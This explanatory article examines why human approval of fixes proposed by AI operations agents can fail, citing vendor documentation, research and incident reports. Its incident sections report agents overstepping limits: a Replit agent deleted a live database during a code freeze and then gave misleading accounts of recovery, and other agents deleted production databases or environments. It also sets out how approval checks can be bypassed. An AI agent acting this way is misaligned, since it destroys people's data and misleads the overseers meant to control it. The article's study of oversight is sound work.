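# Human approval of incident fixes proposed by AI agents: escalation fatigue and rubber-stamping

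## What an approval gate is and how it can fail

An approval gate is a point at which an automated system must stop until a person allows or forbids its next step. In software operations, the work of keeping online services running, that system is increasingly an AI operations agent. The agent is software built on a language model that investigates a failure in a live service and proposes or carries out a fix. The person is usually the on-call engineer. The agent is fast but sometimes wrong, and the engineer is supposed to catch its errors before they reach customers. This depends on the engineer reviewing the fix before deciding, but an engineer can approve it without any review.

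### One incident, from alert to repair

On-call engineers take turns being available, day and night, to deal with failures. Monitoring software sends them a page, an urgent phone alert, when a measurement looks wrong. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services whose users notice a failure at once and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. It says an incident takes six hours of work on average, including diagnosis and the written review afterwards, and so sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift.

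Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent describes an incident of this kind. At 3:47 a.m., the paging service PagerDuty raises an alert about high memory use on a service named prod-api. The agent acknowledges the alert and investigates. It finds that memory use is at 94% after climbing for about two hours, that nobody has deployed new code recently, and that a restart resolved a similar incident in January. It then posts a proposal to the incident thread to restart the service, with these three findings as evidence and Approve and Deny buttons underneath. The engineer approves. The agent restarts the service, finds memory use at 42% and closes the incident.

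That last check matters because a command can succeed without fixing the service. Google's agent, AI Operator, waits for a set period after each fix and opens a new investigation if the alert persists (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, *AI in SRE*).

Microsoft's example is a success story, and the restart was probably the right call, but the engineer still had something to examine. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the causal chain on which an operator could have acted. Its example closely resembles prod-api. A new release of a payment service never clears its cache, so memory fills, payments slow down, checkouts retry, and the extra traffic pushes response times past the agreed limit. A restart relieves the symptom for a while, but rolling back the release removes the cause. Prod-api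 had no recent release to roll back, yet something had been filling its memory since 1:30, and a restart in January had evidently not fixed the problem permanently. An engineer who examined the proposal might have looked at the memory graph, asked what a restart would interrupt, approved it anyway and opened a ticket for the leak. One who pressed Approve half asleep would have got the same result that night and left an identical approval in the log.

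### A gate that checks nothing

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approval mechanisms at several companies share the same logic. The agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which deny rules block some actions, allow rules permit low-risk ones, and the rest go to a person.

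A gate can meet all these requirements even if the approver accepts every fix without reading it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if approvals are pro forma, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states. The organisation then believes it is supervising an agent that is actually running autonomously. This is arguably worse than deliberately running an autonomous agent, because nobody has built the other safeguards that autonomy would require.

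Writers on the subject use three terms for this trouble, often interchangeably, and they mean different things.

Rubber-stamping is approving, for whatever reason, without an examination that could have led to a denial. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has had to draw a legal line between real review and rubber-stamping. Its *Meaningful human involvement* distinguishes a person who has the authority, discretion and competence to change a decision before it takes effect from one who simply applies the system's output. In its recruitment example, a manager trained to review every candidate's score studies the ones the software marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, despite the human click. The same manager reviewed other candidates properly, so rubber-stamping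 describes individual decisions rather than people.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as approval requests accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Demonstrating it requires comparing early approvals with late ones, because low scrutiny could have been there from the first day. One likely mechanism is habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence.

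Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. It can affect even a rested engineer on the first request of a shift. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of it. The standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*), covers two errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a harmful restart. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, for example by never looking into the leak because the agent had not mentioned one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds a related bias called anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a recommendation they see before forming their own view. At an approval gate, people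 nearly always see the recommendation first.

Automation bias and rubber-stamping can occur separately. Suppose an engineer reads all three lines of evidence in the 3:47 proposal, finds them convincing and never opens the memory graph. This is automation bias but not quite rubber-stamping, because the engineer might have denied the proposal if the evidence had been contradictory. A second engineer distrusts the agent but wants to go back to sleep, and clicks Approve without reading the proposal. This is rubber-stamping without automation bias. Fatigue could contribute to either.

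### Four causes of poor review

People usually attribute the failure of an approval gate to the volume of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a thought experiment in which two systems pass an agent's risky actions to a human reviewer, one sending five a day and the other five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is approving out of habit, and a later malicious action gets through. Operations teams knew this pattern long before AI agents arrived. According to Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, when pages come too often, employees second-guess, skim or ignore them, sometimes including a real one.

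Rare errors are a separate problem. An approver who has seen fifty sound proposals in a row has learned that checking seldom finds an error, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). This can happen even with only two proposals a week. It also means that as an agent improves, approvers may miss a larger share of the errors it still makes.

An approval gate can also fail because even a diligent reviewer lacks the information needed to spot a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent requests approval to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file contains the raw invoice rows that the user had said to withhold. In the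 paper's experiment, people who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact action, the original restriction and a linked history of the file approved 24%. Each participant made only 12 scored decisions, so fatigue from a long day of approvals cannot explain the 55%.

The last cause is lack of time. Google calculates that a service promising 99.99% availability over a quarter can be down for about 13 minutes in that period. If the engineer takes five minutes to respond to a total outage, about eight are left for everything else, including reading the proposal. The same chapter warns that stress pushes engineers from deliberate thought towards quick, habitual action. In its example, an alert fires for the fourth time in a week, and it is very tempting to assume that it has the same external cause as the previous three. A proposal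 whose evidence includes "a restart worked last time" encourages the same kind of assumption.

The causes often occur together. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues in medicine that found automation bias most pronounced in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and where the interface invites acceptance by default. It still helps to distinguish the causes, because a remedy for one can do nothing for another or make it worse. Sending fewer requests does not improve an uninformative prompt. Adding evidence to the screen gives the approver more to read, which is a bigger problem for a tired person with forty decisions to make than for someone with one. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 with the linked history.

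### An illustrative team with 400 proposals a month

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a team's agent submits 400 proposals a month, about 13 a day. Eight of them (2%) are faulty, meaning they would do harm or fail to help. The volume is plausible. In a survey by the vendor NeuBird, reported by Carrier Management (2026), 77% of on-call teams said they receive at least ten alerts a day, though not every alert leads to a proposal.

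What matters is the catch rate, the share of faulty proposals that approvers deny. The table assumes that approvers never deny a sound proposal.

| Approver | Faulty proposals denied | Faulty proposals approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 8 | 0 | 98% |
| Catch rate 60% | 4.8 | 3.2 | 98.8% |
| Catch rate 14% | 1.1 | 6.9 | 99.7% |
| Rubber-stamper | 0 | 8 | 100% |

The 60% is an assumed catch rate for a fairly careful approver. The 14% comes from a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each coding session with a plainly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 refused it. The testers were not on-call engineers and the code was not their own, so the result shows how low a catch rate can go but does not predict the rate for any operations team.

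Between those two catch rates lie almost four bad fixes a month, or about 44 a year. The approval rate barely registers the difference. Write p for the share of proposals that are faulty, c for the catch rate, and f for the share of sound proposals that the approver wrongly denies. Then

approval rate = 1 − pc − (1 − p)f

When p is 0.02, a perfect approver's approval rate is only two percentage points lower than a rubber-stamper's. An approver who denies 2% of proposals at random has the same 98% approval rate as the perfect one, but catches only about one faulty proposal every six months. The number of faulty proposals also varies by chance. If each proposal independently has a 2% chance of being faulty, the monthly number has a standard deviation of 2.8, so three denials in a month could come from a flawless approver who received few faulty proposals or a careless one who missed many.

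Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this often-quoted rate to suggest that many of them click through reflexively. They may well do so, and the planted command is good evidence of it. But the rate alone doesn't show it, because a flawless reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts from an agent that errs 3% of the time.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

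Product documents show what a vendor built and recommends, but not how engineers behave when asked to approve a fix. Incident reports prove that a failure can happen and often show how. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because the user had turned the prompts off. These reports can't give a failure rate, because the number of sessions without damage is unknown. Approval logs record real work and give approval rates and approval latency (the time from request to decision), but they seldom mark which proposals were faulty. Experiments can show that a change in the prompt caused a change in decisions, though usually among volunteers doing somebody else's task. Tests that plant faults measure the catch rate directly, but only for the kinds of fault the testers thought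 to plant. Studies of skill examine whether people who mostly supervise can still recognise a bad fix. Downtime calculations estimate the cost of waiting for approval, but don't measure whether the approval was any good. Models work out what would follow if reviewers tired in a particular way, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* states that its results are of this kind and don't come from studies of people.

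There is little research on approval gates for operations agents. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only give advice, six investigate without changing anything, and two carry out fixes on their own within set limits. None was evaluated at the level between investigating and fixing, where the agent prepares an action and a person authorises it. Much of the evidence about approvers therefore has to come from coding, medicine and aviation, on the assumption that an engineer working in the middle of the night behaves roughly like a paid tester, a clinician or a pilot.

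## What vendors' documents say about approval modes, 2024 to 2026

Vendors already sell agents that prepare a fix and wait for a person to authorise it. Their manuals specify who may approve a fix, which actions need approval and how long an approval lasts. These rules can be complicated. In Microsoft's product, for example, a command that an administrator has marked "ask" runs without a request for approval under the default setting for incidents.

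### From runbooks to agents

Approval gates are older than AI agents. Operations teams write runbooks, which are step-by-step procedures for known tasks. Systems Manager, a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can carry out a runbook automatically and pause at a marked step until people approve. AWS's example step requires three approvals from a list of two named users, a group and a role, and times out after seven days. Teams could already set up a gate like this in 2024. But somebody had written the runbook beforehand, so the approvers only had to decide whether to run it now. An AI operations agent composes its fix during the incident, so the approver also has to judge the fix itself.

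Microsoft released its Azure SRE Agent in preview in 2025. *Create and use an Azure SRE Agent (preview)* describes three modes. In Read-only mode the agent inspected services and gave advice. In Review mode it could change them only with express approval, and in Autonomous mode it needed no approval. The guide told customers to select Review. It also said that any action on a customer's behalf would require approval, which contradicted its description of Autonomous mode. Microsoft's current description of run modes no longer includes Read-only, but Microsoft still recommends a ReadOnly mode elsewhere for agents that only monitor.

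AWS moved more slowly. The DevOps Agent that AWS (2025) previewed on 2 December 2025 triaged incidents and guided engineers. When AWS (2026) made it generally available on 31 March 2026, it could also suggest code-level fixes, but people still had to carry them out. On 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, the agent gained "directed actions", which are operations that a user explicitly asks it to perform. Read-only actions are available from the start, but actions that create or modify anything stay off until the customer turns them on. AWS has since renamed the product AWS Ops Agent, although entries in the user guide still had the old name in late October.

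The table sets out the current rules for both products and for Google's AI Operator, as Microsoft, AWS and Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe them.

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent | Google's AI Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve | Users with the role of SRE Agent Administrator | The operator working with the agent | An engineer |
| What needs approval | Changes to Azure infrastructure, in Review mode | Every change | Critical operations, and others that look risky at the time |
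| Starting point | Review for the agent, Autonomous for incident response plans | Changes switched off | Human approval |
| What one approval covers | One proposed action | One action, or matching actions for up to four hours | One plan |
| If nobody answers | The action waits, with no stated time limit | The action waits | Not described |

### Two defaults for one agent

Microsoft states that Review is the default mode for Azure SRE Agent as a whole, but incidents reach the agent through response plans, and the default mode for a plan is Autonomous. Each plan specifies which alerts the agent should handle and how, and the agent-wide setting applies only if a plan has no mode of its own. This seems to mean that an administrator could create an agent, see Review in its settings, add a plan without touching the autonomy field, and end up with an agent that restarts production services on its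 own. Microsoft doesn't explain when a plan would lack a mode, so it is prudent to check every plan.

In March 2026, Microsoft's *Run modes* listed Review as the default for response plans. The newer text lists Autonomous, as does Microsoft's *Run modes* on the agent's own documentation site. Microsoft nevertheless recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test environments, daily health checks and usage reports. An administrator who follows that recommendation for production has to override the default.

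In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email, post to a Teams channel or query an outside data source without approval, unless an administrator has added a rule against it. This is probably sensible for many teams, since a message to colleagues rarely breaks a service, but an email that misinforms customers about an outage is harder to undo than a restart.

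Even in Autonomous mode, the agent shows a different prompt when it lacks permission for an operation, requesting temporary access. Microsoft distinguishes this prompt's "Grant permissions" button from the ordinary "Approve action" button. "Approve action" lets the agent use access it already has, while "Grant permissions" lends it the administrator's own credentials. Someone who habitually clicks whatever button appears could give the agent more access while believing they had approved a routine fix.

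### How "ask" can come to mean "allow"

Azure customers can also write deny, allow and ask rules for particular tools. The agent checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a command that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule runs.

An ask rule pauses the agent only in Review mode. In Autonomous mode, the agent approves the command automatically. If an administrator leaves a response plan on Autonomous and adds an ask rule so that only changes to the company's servers need approval, the agent will still approve those changes without prompting anyone.

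Users can also get around the prompt by adding an allow rule for a single conversation. Any user may add one, although only administrators may approve an action. Microsoft presents this as a convenience for someone who has already validated a tool, and as a temporary override for an on-call engineer. A rule can name one exact command, but it can also use wildcards, and a lone asterisk matches every tool. Going by the two pages together, a user who can't approve a single restart can apparently turn off approval for all restarts in that conversation, unless a global deny rule blocks them. An engineer who has already faced many prompts that night would have an obvious motive to do so.

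Hooks take precedence over all these rules. A hook is a check that an administrator attaches to the agent, as a script or as a prompt for a language model to judge. If a script that runs before a command returns "ask", the agent stops and asks a person, whatever its mode. This hook would have done what the administrator in the example wanted. A hook can also allow a command that a global rule denies, but only administrators can create hooks, and the agent logs every override.

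Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes three problems with hooks. If a hook crashes, the command goes ahead by default, and Microsoft advises changing that setting for any hook that matters to security. A hook that uses a language model to judge commands can't send one to a person for approval, because the agent treats an "ask" response from the model as a pass. Sub-agents can't pause for approval either, so a hook that returns "ask" in a sub-agent blocks the command.

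### One action or four hours of actions

AWS's design relies less on the approver's attention. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested it three days after the release. The customer first registers a role that limits what the agent can do in the account, then turns on directed actions. AWS's ready-made role excludes identity and account management but permits nearly everything else. But for each approved action, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only that operation on the resources involved, and it can get them only for operations on a list that AWS maintains.

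Takayama broke a demonstration system in two ways. In the first, a missing firewall rule kept the application from reaching its database. The agent diagnosed the fault and planned to restore the rule, but could not because that operation was not on AWS's list. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, Takayama pressed Approve, the agent added the route, and the application recovered.

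The agent won't perform some operations, regardless of what the approver decides or how closely they read the request. It won't delete servers, storage, databases or functions, alter the boundaries on its own permissions, or pass a role to another service, which could widen its access indirectly. These limits also block some correct fixes, as the firewall case shows, and they don't stop harmful changes of a permitted kind. If the agent had proposed a wrong network route, the same click would have approved it.

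On the settings screen where customers turn the feature on, AWS promises that "Every change needs your approval," but one approval can cover several changes. According to AWS's command reference, an approval can be for single use or reusable for up to four hours, and it can name one resource or a pattern that matches many. AWS's *ApprovalAction* gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as example button labels. If an engineer approved restarts across a group of servers based on evidence about the first, the agent could restart any of them for up to four hours without another prompt.

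Broad approval can be useful when an incident requires the same operation on thirty servers. With thirty identical prompts, the engineer would learn to click without looking, so one considered decision about the whole batch would probably be better. Broad approval becomes a problem when an engineer chooses it to get rid of the prompts. Keeper, a security vendor whose product governs AI agents in general, has a "Don't ask again for N hours" option, which its *Agentic access policy* describes as a way to reduce repeat prompts for the same activity. This is a reasonable response to fatigue only if the later actions resemble the one the person examined.

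Products also differ in what an approver can do besides accept or refuse. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, describe middleware from LangChain, a maker of tools for building agents, that lets a person approve, edit or reject each call. Azure SRE Agent offers two buttons, Approve and Deny. Since July 2026, AWS has let users refine a proposal before applying it, which helps an engineer who agrees with the diagnosis but thinks the agent has picked the wrong server. With only Approve and Deny, that engineer has to refuse the fix and start a conversation while the service is down, or approve it despite the doubt.

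AWS logs who approved a change but not why. A user can attach a written reason to a rejection, but the service ignores any reason sent with an approval.

### When the approver is asleep

On Azure and AWS, an unanswered proposal doesn't run. Developers who build their own agents have to implement this behaviour themselves, and they can get it wrong in several ways.

*What happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026), a programming tutorial, treats a timeout, a cancelled request or a broken connection to the keyboard as a denial. Its code also makes a denial last for the rest of the task, because a language model may request the same tool again after a refusal. Without that rule, an agent could repeat a request until a tired person approved it.

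Treating silence as a refusal protects the service from a bad fix but leaves the original fault in place until someone responds. The seven-day limit in AWS's runbook example suits a planned change but would be far too long for an outage.

### Google's five levels of autonomy

Google ranks its agents from L0 to L4 by how much they do without a person (Papapanagiotou et al.). At L0, people investigate, approve and carry out every fix. At L1, the agent investigates and suggests a cause, but a person decides on the fix and makes it. At L2, the agent can make the fix once a person has approved the plan. At L3, it approves and carries out fixes by itself in specific, well-defined situations. At L4, it manages whole incidents, including ones that no playbook covers, and tries another approach if its first attempt fails.

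Only L2 has an approval gate, and Google doesn't expect an agent to stay at that level. According to the paper, an agent works at L2 either because a safety check has failed or because people need a short period to gain confidence in the safeguards. AI Operator currently works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents.

A second system tests each action AI Operator proposes before it runs on the live service. It performs a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other changes in progress. If the risk score is high or the service is behaving oddly, the system downgrades an L3 request to L2 and sends it to an engineer. Draining traffic from a group of servers might therefore go through automatically on a quiet night but need approval at peak load. An engineer who receives such a request can infer that something is unusual, because the agent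 normally handles these cases alone. In Azure's Review mode, by contrast, an engineer gets the same two buttons for every infrastructure change.

### Promotion by approval record or by measured precision

Vendors agree that an agent should start under supervision and be given more autonomy later, but they disagree about the conditions for doing so. Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, observe the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. Elsewhere, Microsoft says customers should first trust the agent's behaviour for that kind of failure. In a more cautious post on its community site, Microsoft reserves autonomy for "narrow, trusted incident paths".

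The weakness is in the word "consistently". A rubber-stamper approves everything consistently. Suppose that a share q of the proposals in some pattern is faulty, that the approver denies a share c of the faulty ones, and that the approver never denies a sound one. If the faults are independent, then

probability that all n proposals are approved = (1 − qc)ⁿ

The table shows a hypothetical pattern that comes up 20 times in four weeks, in which one proposal in ten is faulty. It uses the same catch rates as the earlier example of the team with 400 proposals a month.

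| Catch rate | Chance of 20 approvals in a row |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 14% | 75% |
| 0% | 100% |

A type of fix that does harm or fails one time in ten is too unreliable for an agent to carry out unsupervised. It would still pass Microsoft's test about one time in eight with an approver who catches every fault, and would usually pass with one who catches 14% of them. Even if half the proposals were faulty, the second approver would have a 23% chance of producing a spotless record. Fatigue therefore speeds up promotion, because the less carefully people review, the sooner the agent appears ready to work without them.

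A few weeks of approvals is also limited evidence, even when the team reviews carefully. If an approver catches every fault, 20 approvals in a row show only that the fault rate is at most 14%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 approvals in a row for a single pattern, which is three-quarters of all the requests the example team sees in a month.

Microsoft's advice is more defensible if the team looks at the results of fixes as well as the approvals. When a restart ends an incident and nothing else breaks, the team learns something about the fix even if someone approved it carelessly. Results can also mislead, since restarting prod-api cleared the alert but left the memory leak in place. But a team could check whether the alert came back within a week, which isn't in the approval record. Automating a harmless, frequent fix also removes prompts from the queue, which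 might leave people more attention for the rest.

Google promotes AI Operator from L2 to L3 for a given situation only after the agent has a sustained, statistically significant success rate on incidents for which human experts have verified the right fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call these verified records Gold data. If the right fix was to return a particular program to a particular version, the agent has to name both, and a general suggestion to roll back counts as wrong. The main measures are precision, the share of the agent's proposed fixes that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct fixes that it finds. Google repeats the tests every night on recent incidents.

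Experts can't label everything, so Google also uses software-generated labels and checks their reliability against the Gold set. This lets it estimate how far observed precision is from true precision. An approval log can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows which approved proposals were faulty.

Google's method also relies partly on engineers' responses to suggestions. When an engineer declares an incident over, software suggests a description of the fix they used, which they accept, modify or reject. Those answers become Gold labels. A hurried engineer could accept a wrong description, but the risk seems smaller than at an approval gate because the engineer knows what they did and the service is already running again. A more serious limitation is that the paper doesn't report the precision an agent needs for promotion or the precision AI Operator has reached, so outsiders can judge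 the method but not whether Google requires enough precision.

### What vendors told the US government

AI companies have acknowledged approval fatigue more openly in policy submissions than in the instructions for these products. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation consulted companies on the security of AI agents. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary of the replies, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

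The vendors offer arguments rather than measurements, and they benefit commercially when agents stop less often, though their arguments may still be right. Microsoft's Review mode doesn't follow Microsoft's own argument, because it requests approval for every change to Azure infrastructure. An administrator who wants it to request approval only for serious or doubtful changes has to set that up with rules and hooks. Google's automatic downgrade is closer to what Microsoft recommended.

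A post on Microsoft's community site shows how an important decision can look like a formality. Its author staged two failures and reported that the agent resolved both with minimal human intervention, "just approval clicks". One fix stopped some runaway processes. In the other case, a web application couldn't reach its database because someone had disabled public access to the database server. The agent's fix was to enable public access again and add a firewall rule. That was right in the test, but in a real company a security team might have closed that access on purpose, and the approver would be the last person who could find out before the agent reopened it.

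Manuals cannot show how often approvers make that kind of enquiry. These documents also don't show how many Azure customers have left their response plans on Autonomous, or how often AWS operators choose the broader approval. AWS's published customer stories are about speed, and none mentions a denied proposal. In one, Western Governors University resolved a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours.

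## Incident reports in which approval was skipped or uninformed

Public incident reports sometimes describe what the person in charge saw and did before an agent caused harm.

### How 290 reports were gathered and coded

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents misusing files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where developers report software bugs, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of software vulnerabilities. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor account for two-thirds of the reports. The paper excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

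Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a flaw with no demonstrated harm. The researchers read 100 reports to define a set of causes, had an AI agent label all 290, then checked its output and refined the definitions. A report could be assigned several causes. The language model was a contributing cause in 168 reports, the software that runs the model's commands in 218, and the user's review in 105.

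Of those 105 reports, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 an uninformative prompt, so six must have involved both. Automatic approval usually meant "YOLO mode", a setting that lets the agent act without prompting. The study attributes this choice to fatigue, since a session can otherwise bring hundreds of prompts. That is plausible, but people also turn prompts off for other reasons. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Some coders want to save time, according to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026).

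The study has no label for someone who saw a clear prompt and approved it without reading it. This is the most familiar kind of rubber-stamping, but public reports are a poor source of evidence about it because the person may not remember the click or may not want to admit to it. The 105 reports are therefore good evidence that people remove approval gates and that prompts can be obscure, but little evidence of how often people approve a clear prompt without reading it.

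### Why a command can hide its effect

An approval prompt usually shows the command the agent wants to run, and the approver has to work out what it will do, which is hard when the command is long. In one of the study's examples, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user could also choose not to be asked about that editing command again.

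Short commands can be just as obscure. The command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever is in setup.py, so an approver who hasn't opened the file doesn't know what they are authorising. A routine build command can also look normal and still run code from a malicious dependency, which might read the user's private login key.

A command's effect can also change between one minute and the next, as the engineer Alexey Grigorev discovered on 26 February 2026. Grigorev runs free online courses and was using Claude Code to set up a second website. He described the incident as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

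The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left the state file on his old laptop, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across in an archive and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder without Grigorev noticing. It then proposed running "terraform destroy" because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items individually.

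That command would have removed the duplicates if run with the first state file, but with the second it deleted the production database, the network and the servers. The database held two and a half years of coursework, and its automatic backups disappeared with it. AWS found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

Claude Code can ask for permission before it acts, but Grigorev had turned on a mode that skips those checks. He wrote that he didn't stop the command, while in the interview he recalled thinking it made sense and deciding to "nuke it". Grigorev teaches Terraform, and in both accounts he saw the command and a plausible reason for it. He would probably have approved an ordinary prompt showing the same two things, but he might not have approved one that listed what the command would delete. Terraform normally prints such a list and waits for the user to type "yes", but Grigorev's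 timeline describes an auto-approve command, which skips the wait.

Grigorev had interrupted the agent earlier that evening, but only after it had created some resources. Watching an agent is a poor substitute for requiring approval when the agent can do damage quickly. In April 2026, a Cursor agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to PocketOS's founder, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single request to the cloud provider removed the database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, which left almost no time to intervene. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the data was later recoverable.

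### Replit's gate was a written instruction

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. SFist (2025) describes screenshots he posted that refer to a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

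That directive describes an approval gate, but it was only text given to a language model, and evidently nothing in the software held the command back until Lemkin agreed. He didn't approve the deletion and had no proposal to examine. The file study found 38 reports in which a model ignored an instruction, and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text during a long session. A better model might fix the first problem but not the second, because it can't follow an instruction that is missing from its working text.

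Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, so it isn't in dispute. The agent's explanations deserve less trust. In its messages, the agent attributed the deletion to panic, which news reports repeated, and said that restoring the data wouldn't work, but Lemkin then restored it. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), still lists permanent data loss as a reason for classifying the case as an incident. Anyone using such a database to count irrecoverable losses would wrongly include this one.

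Masad promised a planning-only mode, in which users could talk to the agent without risking live code. He also promised to separate the development and production databases, which SaaStr judged would have prevented the deletion. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database. This separation protects live data even when the user isn't paying attention, which an approval prompt can't do.

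### What is known about the Kiro outage

AWS and its employees describe the company's December 2025 disruption differently, which makes it harder to reconstruct. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that engineers had let AWS's coding agent Kiro make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

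An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that an outage had affected a cost-management service. In its public statement, Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed "user error", specifically a role misconfigured with the wrong permissions. It argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that the statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

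The first of two possible approval gates was in Kiro itself, which Amazon says requests authorisation before any action by default. The engineer may have wrongly approved the deletion when prompted, or may have configured Kiro earlier to act without asking. Outsiders can't tell which happened from Amazon's statements, which also don't describe what the engineer saw.

The second possible check was approval by another engineer. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon says the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Both accounts can be true, because an agent with the same permissions as the engineer would also have the excessive ones. Amazon also says it introduced mandatory peer review for production access afterwards,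 which supports the newspaper's report that no second approval was needed, but not necessarily its account of what caused the outage.

The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said that in both outages engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". Amazon told the newspaper that the second incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

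### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

A separate dispute began in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers did not need the sign-off, and in a public correction it denied introducing any new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

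Internal documents suggest that Amazon did tighten its controls on changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC obtained a note in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day programme covering 335 critical systems, with two reviews and written documentation required before each change goes live. If those rules applied to every change, whether or not anyone had used AI, Amazon's denial could be literally true, and the report of a rule for junior engineers would be wrong.

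Amazon says only one of the retail incidents involved AI. In that incident, an engineer decided to act on inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior reviewer who saw only the resulting change might have approved it too. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to open the wiki page and notice its age, or already know that the advice was wrong.

### Practitioners on write access

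Incident responders disagree about whether an agent should be able to make changes during an incident, and their views are based on experience rather than measurement. Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, quoted in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), favours read-only access. Long considered an exception for trivial cases but rejected it, because write access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous, and responders who are already confused shouldn't also have to undo a strange decision made at machine speed.

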